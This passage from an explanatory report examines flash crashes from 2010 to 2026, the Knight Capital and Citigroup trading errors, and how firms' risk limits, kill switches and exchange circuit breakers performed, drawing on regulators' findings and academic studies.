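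Although the 16 accounts' share of all trading fell from 34 percent on the three earlier days to 29 percent on 6 May, total volume more than doubled, so they traded many more contracts than usual. But together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, long-term investors sold some 34,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. Most of the difference went to a group the researchers call Opportunistic Traders, which includes arbitrageurs. The fast firms were therefore much too small to absorb the sale at their usual level of risk. In his slides on the research, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle (2014) concludes that the fast firms' holdings were too small to cause or prevent the crash, but that their rapid trading sped up the 9 percent sale.

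To find out whether the fast firms changed their behaviour as prices fell, Kirilenko and colleagues fitted an equation to each second of trading:

Δy(t) = α + φΔy(t−1) + δy(t−1) + β₀Δp(t) + β₁Δp(t−1) + … + β₂₀Δp(t−20) + ε(t)

Here *y* is the number of contracts a group of accounts holds, Δ*y* is the change in that number over one second, and Δ*p* is the change in price. The coefficient δ measures how quickly the group returns to its usual holding, and the β coefficients measure how its buying and selling relate to price changes in the same second and the 20 seconds before it. α is a constant, and ε is what the equation doesn't explain. The researchers then allowed every coefficient to differ during the fall. Only one of the price coefficients differed significantly for the 16 fast accounts, while many did for the Market Makers.

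The fast accounts' usual behaviour was less benign than the term "market making" suggests. They tended to take the last of the buyers' orders just before the price dropped. On the earlier days, they did 34 percent of the selling that accepted a buyer's posted price. Their share rose to 55 percent among the last 100 contracts sold before the best available bid fell, then dropped to 15 percent just afterwards. They did much the same on 6 May. On a normal day, new buyers soon replace the orders that the fast accounts take.

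The study's data covered only completed trades, so the researchers couldn't follow orders that firms placed and then cancelled. They make no claim about causes, because holdings and prices affect each other. They found little significant change over 13 minutes, but this doesn't prove that nothing changed. The study is also not wholly independent of the official account, since the four researchers had all worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors, and the joint report drew on an early version of the paper.

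### Disputes over the cause

The algorithm sold more contracts during the recovery than during the fall, which makes it hard to blame the crash on the sale alone. The sale might have done little harm on a day with more buyers. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara measured the imbalance between buying and selling in successive blocks of volume to estimate how likely market makers were to be trading against better-informed people. Their estimate was abnormally high hours before the sale began at 2:32 pm. If market makers were already close to withdrawing, the sale may have been only the last of several pressures.

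The market-data firm Nanex objected that the seller's algorithm could hardly have driven the price down, because it posted offers and waited for buyers and never sent orders that would trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, studied the seller's own trades and found that about half came from orders with a price limit and half from market orders, which accept the best price available. That contradicts Nanex's claim. They also argue that the link between the E-mini and a large fund that tracks the same index may have broken down. Arbitrageurs normally spread a large sale across both markets, and without them the E-mini's own buyers would have had to absorb more of it.

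A different explanation emerged in April 2015, when British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before they can be filled. A large block of sell orders leads other traders and their programs to expect a fall. Sarao's program kept such a block slightly above the market price and moved it whenever the price changed, so the orders were hardly ever filled. The CFTC alleged that on 6 May 2010 the orders were worth up to about $200 million and at times made up more than a fifth of the visible sell orders. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016. In January 2020, a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

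Sarao's method was what Scharre calls behavioural hacking. His contribution to the crash is less certain. He switched the program off at about 2:40 pm, just before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on other days without a crash. His orders may have helped to drive buyers away earlier in the afternoon. His guilty plea established that he had deceived other traders, but it did not establish whether the market would have crashed without him.

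These explanations are largely compatible, since a nervous market, a false signal and a badly specified sale could all have been necessary for the crash. Regulators needed almost five months and confidential records from many firms to produce an account, and even that was disputed.

### US Treasury bonds, October 2014

On 15 October 2014, US government debt prices rose sharply and fell back within twelve minutes. The yield on the ten-year Treasury note, which falls when its price rises, dropped from 2.02 percent just after 9:33 am to 1.86 percent six minutes later, and was back at 1.99 percent before 9:45. The yield had moved further within a day only three times since 1998, each time after major policy news. This time, the only notable news was a slightly disappointing retail sales report released an hour earlier.

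The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015), written with four other agencies, found no single cause for the swing. It identified several large trades earlier that morning but no direct link between any single trade and the swing. Investors' overall holdings barely changed during the twelve minutes. By contrast, the fall in European shares in May 2022 began with a mistake by one Citigroup trader.

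They did find that firms had become much less willing to trade large amounts. Between 9:30 and 9:45 am, the volume of orders waiting in the market for the ten-year note was about a fifth of its average for the year, although trading volume during the swing was six to ten times normal. Firms that trade their own money, almost entirely by computer, kept their buying and selling prices close together but offered smaller amounts. Banks moved their prices further apart and for a time offered almost nothing for sale. Anyone who wanted to trade $100 million of ten-year notes, a large but not unusual amount, would have had to accept prices far from the best displayed.

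Some firms switched off their automated quotes and traded by hand or by voice to reduce their own risk. Safeguards are meant to allow this kind of human intervention. A person on the telephone can't post prices continuously as a program does, so the switch probably left fewer orders for other traders, but the investigators did not measure how much it moved the price.

People had time to act during those twelve minutes, but they had little idea what they were responding to. Nine months later, five agencies with trading records accurate to the millisecond still could not explain why the price had turned. Unlike in the 2010 crash, trading was not halted, and the main Treasury platforms did not have to cancel any trades.

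### Sterling, October 2016

The pound's fall two years later was much faster. At seven minutes past midnight in London on 7 October 2016, it began to drop against the dollar, losing nearly 10 percent in about 40 seconds and recovering most of that within ten minutes. Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018), in *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, found that just before the fall, traders on one of the main currency platforms had orders to buy and sell about £60 million near the market price. Seventeen seconds after the fall began, there were almost no orders to buy.

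The three Bank of England staff members estimated from past trading that the observed selling should have moved the price by between 1.03 and 2.87 percent. The pound fell 1.8 percent in the first 15 seconds, so a large sale split into small orders could explain that part of the fall. It could not explain the rest, which suggests that potential buyers had withdrawn.

The BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) also found several causes, and emphasized the time of day and automatic amplifiers, such as sales by firms hedging options. It was early morning in Asia, and London's specialists had gone home. The BIS investigators thought the staff on duty, who knew less about which algorithms suited the conditions, had probably amplified the fall. Noss and colleagues note that some of these staff also had lower risk limits and less appetite for risk. The limits protected each bank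 from a large loss by an inexperienced trader, but also meant the banks could buy fewer pounds when almost everybody else was selling.

An automatic pause in sterling futures may also have made the fall worse. Some market makers used the futures price to set their currency prices, and they had less information when it disappeared. The BIS investigators, quoted in Pound Sterling Live's *Sterling's Flash-Crash Solved and Extreme Market Dysfunction is to Blame*, write that the pause and the lack of buyers on the main platform encouraged firms relying on data from those venues to withdraw. Noss and colleagues caution that it is difficult to know how much weight to give this explanation.

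Nobody could have diagnosed the problem and arranged a response in 40 seconds. The human decisions that mattered came earlier, when banks chose who would work that shift, how much they could risk and which algorithms they could use.

### India's closing auction, August 2026

In 2026, India's exchanges introduced an auction to set the official closing price of shares. Each exchange collects orders after ordinary trading ends, then matches them at one price. Business Today's *Explained* (2026) traces the change to requests from index fund managers, who wanted a closing price that made it easier to match the return of a share index.

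On 3 August, the official close of the Nifty, India's main share index, jumped nearly 200 points after regular trading ended at 3:15 pm, Outlook Money reported. The move was small compared with the earlier crashes, but it confused investors who thought trading had finished. *NSE clarifies Closing Auction Session (CAS) worked as intended*, a post on an Indian trading forum, relays dealers' explanation that brokers told their traders to stop ordinary trading before the auction. By this account, few institutions then offered shares for sale, so firms trading their own money could ask for much higher prices, and funds that still had to buy had little choice but to pay. The account is second-hand, and no official inquiry has confirmed it.

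The auction's rules also gave buyers less protection than they have in ordinary trading. The NSE, the exchange where the jump occurred, switched off the control that normally stops orders from trading too far from the market price. It also let algorithms place market orders, which it otherwise bars them from doing. It isn't clear whether either rule contributed to the jump.

If the dealers are right, speed had little to do with it. The funds' traders had time to see prices rising but, like the algorithm in 2010, they had instructions to complete a trade and no price at which to stop.

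## How well have risk limits and kill switches worked inside firms?

In the crashes of 2010, 2014 and 2016, prices moved because of what many firms did at once. A firm's own safeguards should work better when the fault is in its own systems, because it can see the faulty orders and stop them. Regulators have published detailed accounts of two such failures. Knight Capital, a US broker, had hardly any automatic limits on the system that failed in 2012, and it lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended trading. Citigroup had many limits in 2022, and they blocked most of a mistaken $444 billion order, but the bank still sold $1.4 billion of shares before anyone stopped it.

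### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight's trading, for itself and its customers, made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. A program called SMARS received orders from the rest of Knight's system, split them into smaller "child" orders where necessary and sent these to the exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so its customers could take part.

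Knight meant the new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, explains how Power Peg became dangerous. The function originally counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg. The new code then reused the yes-or-no setting, or flag, that had once switched Power Peg on for each order.

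Knight began installing the new code on SMARS's eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time, and a technician missed one. Nobody noticed, because Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check. On the missed server, the flag still started Power Peg, which now had nothing to make it stop.

When the market opened at 9:30 am on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders for customer orders that were already complete. From 212 small orders, Knight made 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies. In 37 of those companies, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent. By the time Knight stopped, it owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have in the other 74.

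Knight did have controls, but none of them could stop this:

- It checked orders for errors before they reached SMARS, but the fault was inside SMARS. No control compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it.
- It had a price limit 9.5 percent away from the best price on offer, but the limit didn't cover orders like these 212, which had arrived before the market opened.
- It had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades, but going over the limit didn't block further orders.
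- Its main risk screen showed positions only after the trades had happened. The screen didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

Elsewhere at Knight, one trading group had the kind of control that SMARS lacked. Some of the group's strategies shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit.

From 8:01 am, an hour and a half before the market opened, a Knight system sent a group of employees 97 emails that referred to SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw on the risk screen that a large position was building up, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account held trades from several sources.

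Knight's technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, presumably because the trouble had started on the new code's first day. But those servers still held Power Peg, so new orders activated it there too. The SEC concluded that technical staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

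Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. The rule already required Knight to block orders that would take the whole firm past a preset capital limit.

### How much a firm loses before someone stops the program

The loss from a runaway program is roughly

rate of loss × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

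Knight's $460 million over 45 minutes is an average of about $10.2 million a minute. The real rate wasn't constant, and the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of its positions. At the average rate, delay would have cost:

| Time before the program stops | Loss |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $0.9 million |
| 1 minute | $10 million |
| 10 minutes | $102 million |
| 30 minutes | $307 million |
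| 45 minutes | $460 million |

Even if an alert came within the five seconds that RTS 6 allows, most of the loss would occur while people worked out what it meant.

A hard position limit, which blocks any order that would take the firm past it, works differently. The loss can't be much more than

position limit × fall in the value of the position

Knight lost about 7 percent of the $6.65 billion in unwanted positions it built up. The positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, so they would have passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second. If the limit had blocked new orders, a 7 percent loss on $2 million would have been about $140,000, and the position would not have grown while staff looked for the fault.

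With a faster program, a firm can lose more money in each second that people take to respond, but the most it can lose under a hard limit stays the same. This is the main difference between controls that limit size and controls that depend on reaction time.

A hard limit caps the size of a position but not the price movement, so a firm can keep losing money on a $2 million position that it leaves open. The limit also has to count orders that have been sent but not yet filled. Suppose a program with a $2 million limit holds $1.9 million of shares and sends fifty more buy orders of $100,000 each before the first reply comes back. If the limit counts only completed trades, the program may end up with $6.9 million of shares. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits with this gap. RTS 6, a later European Commission regulation, closes the gap by requiring firms to count every order against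 their limits as soon as they send it.

Someone must also set the limit. A low limit will sometimes stop a program that is working properly, so traders have a reason to ask for a high one.

### Citigroup, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset a client's trade. At 8:54 am, the trader typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index, each worth more than $7,600, instead of the box for dollars. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), this created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

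The trader checked the size in one field, which normally multiplied the units by the index price. But a data feed had failed and the system used a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the correct total.

Traders could dismiss the order system's soft blocks with a click but could not override its hard blocks. At 8:56, a single pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks. The rest were soft, and the trader overrode them all without scrolling down. One of the soft blocks was a $100 million limit on the whole basket, but its warning didn't give the basket's value because the system had no market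 data to calculate it from.

A final box showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK", and the orders went to an execution algorithm that was to sell the shares over the rest of the day.

| What happened to the basket | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped orders before they reached the algorithm | 58 | $248 billion |
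| The algorithm's system refused orders for lack of data or because markets were closed | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended orders after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders could still trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| The algorithm had already sold shares | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Both the limits and the choice of a VWAP algorithm, which sold gradually, greatly reduced the amount sold. An algorithm instructed to finish quickly could have sold much more in the same time.

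Citigroup had no hard limit in London on the value of a whole basket. Its New York desk had had one since May 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022, but the bank had never extended it to London. Another hard limit rejected any order larger than 95 percent of a share's average daily volume, but it covered only orders that traders sent straight to an exchange, not those that went through the algorithms. The FCA found that either limit, had it applied, would have stopped every order in the basket.

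A third control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile. Nobody reviewed the threshold afterwards, and on 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders.

People were watching the algorithms too, but they didn't catch the error. The desk responsible for monitoring them had staff on leave and had handed over at 8:48 to a desk that normally watched clients' orders. Within about six seconds of the start of selling, 284 alerts about unusually large orders appeared on the covering desk's system, but the desk didn't pass them on. Its staff rang other trading desks and read news services to find out why the market was falling.

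A separate risk team used software that had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the selling had ended, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

The trader found the mistake at 9:07, when a risk screen showed that the desk was $800 million short in European shares and the short position was growing rapidly. The trader had expected the desk to be about $1.1 billion long. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30. An index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

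The selling lasted 13 minutes and 50 seconds, so the loss averaged about $3.5 million a minute. The trader took more than ten minutes to notice the problem and about three and a half more to find and cancel the order. A perfect kill switch would have shortened the selling by only those three and a half minutes.

Citigroup added the basket limit, extended the volume limit and restored the 5 percent threshold within eleven days. It also cut the hard limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million. The new basket limit is $4 billion, nearly 70 times the sale the trader intended, so a basket mistakenly entered as $3 billion could still pass. The lower limit on each order would catch some of these errors, but not one spread evenly over hundreds of stocks.

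The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA. The PRA found that it had repeatedly told the firm about weak trading controls since 2018, and that the firm's own auditors had also found weaknesses. In one incident in May 2018, the firm bought 2 million shares in a closing auction without making the matching sale, and lost $2.7 million. Staff had dealt with alerts one after another because their system did not rank them by size. The PRA also found that Citigroup tested each of its systems separately and never followed an order through all of them.

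### What a kill switch does

A kill switch can operate at three points between a trading program and the market.

RTS 6 requires a firm's kill switch to work on all of its unfilled orders or any part of them, so the firm must be able to trace each order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, clarified in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm can combine several switches and procedures, provided that a single decision is enough to withdraw all orders or any group of them.

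A broker that gives clients direct access to an exchange must be able to stop a client's orders. The broker can do this even if the client's own systems have frozen.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires exchanges to be able to cancel a firm's unfilled orders if the firm asks because it can't delete them itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or if the exchange or a regulator has ordered a suspension.

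A faulty program can keep sending new orders after the firm cancels its existing ones. At Knight, cancelling orders would have achieved little unless someone had also disconnected SMARS. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to have separate arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

A kill switch also does not reverse completed trades. Knight still had its $6.65 billion of positions after it stopped sending orders. Using the switch can leave even a healthy firm exposed. Suppose a market maker has bought $50 million of shares and is selling index futures to protect itself against a fall. If someone presses the kill switch when the firm has sold only $20 million of futures, the other $30 million of shares has no protection, and a 2 percent fall in the market would cost $600,000. The firm must then sell those shares, or futures against them, some other way while its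 usual programs are off and earning nothing.

Stopping always brings these costs, but it helps only if something is really wrong. Staff who don't know what is causing a problem therefore tend to look for the cause before stopping trading, as Knight's did. To settle some of these decisions in advance, RTS 6 requires firms to have a policy on when to use the kill switch and a plan for the positions left over. Compliance staff must also be able to reach someone with access to the switch at all times. In the UK, the PRA (2018) expects firms to make someone responsible for the kill switch, document the procedures, and have independent staff review them at least once a year.

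### Stopping when nobody can see the program

*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) describes a firm that used its kill switch before anything had gone wrong with its trading. Min and Borch and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions, and the two also did fieldwork at Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff. Tyler trades futures, mainly on an exchange whose computers are in Aurora, Illinois, and a machine-learning system develops its strategies.

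In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both undersea cables that connected Tyler to the United States. The network company had laid them far apart so that one accident wouldn't break both. Tyler's trading program ran on a server in Aurora and carried on normally, but the staff in London could no longer monitor it at full speed. The exchange offered a slower manual tool. The head of trading decided this wasn't good enough and activated the kill switch, and Tyler withdrew from the market.

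According to Min and Borch, trading firms routinely use a kill switch when losses become excessive, but Tyler used one only because it could no longer monitor the program. The decision still took almost 30 minutes. Min and Borch think most firms would react much faster to a failure in trading itself, but they note that Knight collapsed in 45 minutes. At Knight's average rate of loss, a 30-minute delay would have cost about $307 million. Software could have made Tyler's decision at once, since the trigger was a lost connection and the only judgment a person had to make was whether the slower tool would be adequate.

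In 2018, Tyler hired a US law firm to simulate a disaster in which several faults combined while Tyler's monitoring was also broken. Engineers had to relax some of Tyler's controls to make this possible. The lawyers judged the normal protections to be extremely strong, though Tyler was paying them, and Tyler tightened some monitoring procedures afterwards. Tyler let the researchers publish its name, and they think it has probably gone further than most firms, so its example shows what a careful firm can do rather than what is usual.

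Min and Borch compare their findings with Scharre's work on autonomous weapons. Scharre argues that organisations such as aircraft carrier crews stay safe because skilled people are present to correct errors, but nobody is present while a fully autonomous weapon operates. The weapon would have to be as reliable as the organisation, and Scharre says there is no precedent for that. Tyler could withdraw when it could no longer see what its program was doing, but the drone operators in Ukraine whom Petraeus and Flanagan describe launch their aircraft expecting to lose the link.

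### What regulators have found since 2025

The Knight and Citigroup cases are known because the firms' controls failed. A limit that blocks a mistaken order rarely makes the news, so regulators' reviews of ordinary firms are a useful check. In its 2025 review of ten firms, the FCA found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them.

The people responsible for the controls were a weaker point. In some firms, the FCA found no clear record of who was in charge of the controls. Some compliance staff had little oversight of them and poorly understood how they worked. Some firms that bought algorithms had a poor understanding of how the sellers had developed them.

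Citigroup's experience shows that a control can exist for years at a setting that nobody reviews. Knight's compliance department had approved the firm's controls the year before the failure. Compliance staff and their colleagues had listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but they never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, a question that someone with better technical knowledge of the program might have raised.

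The FCA required two of the ten firms to give formal written assurances of improvement, known as attestations. It disclosed this in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), its reply to a freedom of information request, and added that it had sent firms no further data requests since the review.

A wider European check had similar results. According to *Mind the gaps*, a commentary by the consultancy Deloitte, ESMA and national regulators examined pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024 to follow up on the crash that Citigroup's order set off. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that their practices differed and were "not always robust". In February 2026, ESMA (2026) published guidance to help national regulators supervise these controls more consistently.

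Recent US enforcement cases concern much the same faults. In 2026, the broker TD Securities agreed to pay $85,000 to the exchange Nasdaq Texas over weaknesses that began in 2021 at Cowen, a firm it later absorbed. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports that one limit, based on a share's average daily volume, was too high to be useful. Until July 2025, the firm also had no proper system for recording and reviewing traders' decisions to override soft blocks.

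FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* adds that Cowen's price check let orders for shares above $50 stray 5 percent during regular hours, although the exchange treats a 3 percent gap as a clear error. Cowen also didn't apply the check when clients changed an order electronically, so an order could pass and then become faulty.

In an earlier case, FINRA fined GTS Securities $100,000. FX News Group's *FINRA fines GTS Securities for failing to prevent entry of erroneous orders* reports that from October 2019 until at least January 2022, GTS had no written rules on when staff could override or disable a risk control. The sums are tiny compared with Knight's loss, but a hard limit that staff can switch off at will protects a firm no better than a soft warning, and one Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of those with a single click.

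### When many firms stop at once

Good controls inside each firm may still make a market less stable. Min and Borch explain this with the theory of "normal accidents", which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in ways people can't foresee and affect one another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Safety devices can increase the risk by adding new interactions. Min and Borch argue that markets have both features, however careful the individual firms are.

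At the time of the 2010 flash crash, many firms received share prices directly from each exchange and compared them with a slower public feed that combined prices from all the exchanges. On the afternoon of the crash, the New York Stock Exchange's data reached the public feed more than 20 seconds late, on average, for some shares. Firms' programs found that the prices didn't match and stopped trading. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but it took still more buyers out of the market. The SEC and CFTC did not think these pauses were a dominant cause of the crash, but later researchers gave them more weight.

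Stop-loss orders can interact in a similar way. A stop-loss order automatically sells a holding once its price falls to a chosen level, to limit the owner's loss. The sale may push the price low enough to trigger another firm's order, and that sale may trigger a third. The orders stay hidden until they trigger, so no firm can see how many are waiting below the current price.

Min and Borch suggest that exchanges could require market makers to keep trading through turbulent periods. At the time of their study, the London Stock Exchange required derivatives market makers to be present for only half of a normal trading day, and an exchange in Amsterdam excused them during extreme volatility. They accept that a stricter duty would have to leave room for firms' own safeguards. A market maker that must keep buying as prices fall will eventually reach its position limit, and would then have to break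 either the exchange's rule or its own limit.

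## What do automatic trading halts do that people cannot?

If one firm stops trading, its rivals can carry on. An exchange can stop every firm at once, so stopping puts no firm at a disadvantage. The futures exchange did this in 2010 when it paused trading for five seconds. Traders could not have arranged that pause among themselves in time.

A circuit breaker lets an exchange's computer stop trading faster than a person could. The computer compares prices with a limit that people chose months or years earlier, and needs no further approval to stop trading when prices reach it. The pause gives people several minutes to find out why prices moved, check their own systems and decide what they are willing to pay. Trading usually restarts with an auction that combines all the buy and sell orders sent during the pause.

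### When trading stops in the US

US stock exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. The current rules compare the S&P 500 index with its close on the previous day:

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 pm | From 3:25 pm |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13 percent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20 percent | Halt for the rest of the day | Halt for the rest of the day |

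The 7 and 13 percent halts can each happen only once a day.

A scheme called limit up-limit down (LULD) sets price bands for individual shares and funds. It replaced a simpler scheme introduced after the 2010 flash crash. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) sets out the current rules. A computer calculates a reference price for each share, normally its average price over the last five minutes, and exchanges must prevent trades outside a band around that price. For shares above $3, the band is 5 percent on either side for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10 percent for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands, and some bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

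Suppose a large company's shares have a reference price of $25, so the band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. Bad news then drives buyers away, and the lowest asking price drops to $23.75. No exchange may execute a trade below that price, and a 15-second countdown begins. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $23.75 before it ends, or the sellers withdraw them, trading continues. Otherwise the share's main exchange declares a pause of at least five minutes, which applies to every US trading venue.

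In 2025, shares and funds entered this countdown 97,195 times, which led to 10,763 pauses, about 43 a day. In roughly eight cases out of nine, the orders cleared within 15 seconds without anyone having to act.

During a pause, the exchange collects orders for the auction. It then looks for the price at which the most shares can change hands. In a simplified example, the orders might look like this:

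| Price | Shares buyers would take | Shares sellers would sell | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24.00 | 8,000 | 45,000 | 8,000 |
| $23.50 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| $23.00 | 34,000 | 36,000 | 34,000 |
| $22.50 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |

The share reopens at $23, below the old limit, and its new band runs from $21.85 to $24.15. The price still fell, but the halt made sure that there were buyers for 34,000 shares when it did, unlike in 2010, when some shares traded at stub quotes of one cent.

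The reference price follows the market, so the bands catch sudden falls better than large but gradual ones. A share that drops steadily by 1 percent a minute is only about 2.5 percent below its five-minute average, well inside a 5 percent band, so it could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without a pause. The market-wide rule measures from the previous day's close, so it catches slow falls, but only in the whole index.

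### The halts of March 2020

The market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading four times in ten days at the start of the pandemic. It had stopped trading only once before, in 1997. Exchanges, FINRA and advisers from trading firms reviewed the four pandemic halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date | Time of the 7 percent halt | Fall in the index by the close |
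|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | 7.6 percent |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | 9.5 percent |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | 12 percent |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | 5.2 percent |

On 16 March, the halt came one second after the market opened, before most shares in the index had completed their opening auctions. On three of the four days, the index finished below the level at which trading had stopped.

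The working group judged the halts by whether trading became calmer, not by whether prices recovered. It measured how much the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices changed each second. These changes were unusually large on the four mornings, but soon after trading resumed they fell to about the level of other days in that turbulent spring. All shares in the index were trading again within 15 minutes of each halt ending. The group concluded that the halts had apparently calmed the market without doing harm, and recommended keeping the thresholds.

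That comparison can't show what would have happened without a halt, and the group's members were reviewing rules they ran or traded under. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one, a method called difference-in-differences. It found that share prices became more volatile immediately after trading reopened and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. Investment Executive reported that a study by the exchanges' trade group likewise found that selling pressure eased after the halts while that gap widened.

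Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, doubts that the halts were needed. Chen told MIT's business school that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold. Investors were learning that a pandemic would shut down much of the economy, so prices had good reason to fall.

### Evidence from single shares

*Market impacts of circuit breakers*, a working paper for ESMA by Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020), tracked 10,000 shares, funds and other instruments on European venues from April to December 2016 and found 8,896 halts in the trading of individual instruments. Prices were significantly less volatile after the halts, which did not seem to stop prices from reflecting new information. However, the gap between buying and selling prices widened, so investors paid more to trade.

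A before-and-after comparison can make a halt look more effective than it is. If traders panic because they expect a halt, it will appear to calm a panic that it helped to cause. Brogaard and Roshak (2016), as summarised by Guillaumie and colleagues, avoided this problem by using the period when US regulators had introduced single-share breakers for some shares but not others. They compared the two groups as prices approached the level that would trigger a halt. Extreme price moves were less frequent and less severe in the shares with breakers, and there was no sign of a rush to trade before the halt. Well-informed traders held back instead, because a halt would have left them unable to use what they knew.

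### August 2015, when the halts got in one another's way

On 24 August 2015, US share prices opened sharply lower after falls abroad. The price bands triggered 1,278 pauses that day, compared with 39 on a typical day. Exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade on an exchange, accounted for 1,061 of that day's pauses. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) published an account by Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016), *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*.

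A fund that owns 500 companies' shares should be worth about as much as those shares. Market makers keep the two prices together by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. To do this, they need current prices for the shares and must be able to trade them. That morning, many of the shares were paused or had not yet opened, so some market makers stopped trading the funds. The funds' prices then fell much further than the value of their holdings, which triggered more pauses. Trading in each of 79 securities on the main exchange for such funds was paused at least five times.

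Rising prices triggered over 60 percent of the pauses. At that time, the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the trading day, so a fund that opened at $100 could drop to $90 before reaching its limit. After 9:45 am the band narrowed to 5 percent, and the fund, with a reference price of $90, could rise only to $94.50 before it hit the limit again. The rule thus made it easier for prices to fall than to recover. Exchanges have since dropped the double width at the opening.

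Market makers gave other reasons for offering less that morning:

- They feared a market-wide halt, which would have left them holding whatever they had just bought.
- They thought exchanges might later cancel some trades, leaving them with one half of a hedged position.
- Some had reached the risk limits that the Market Access Rule requires and needed a person to override them.
- Some firms' programs probably treated the extreme prices as faulty data and shut down.

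As in 2010, precautions that were sensible for each firm left the market short of buyers.

The pauses were only part of the cause. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* traces them to a jump in trading volume and a withdrawal by market makers, the firms that normally supply buy and sell orders. Funds that usually moved with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause. Much of the trouble therefore began with heavy selling of the whole market, and the pauses then made it harder for market makers to correct the funds' prices. In its account, the NYSE also plays down its own part. Its specialists open some shares by hand on volatile days, and by 9:40 am they had opened only 54 percent of its securities.

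### Selling before the halt

China's experience in January 2016 suggests that the prospect of a halt can do harm before the halt begins. Its new market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. The market reached both limits on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule. It reached both again on 7 January, and exchanges closed for the day 30 minutes after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

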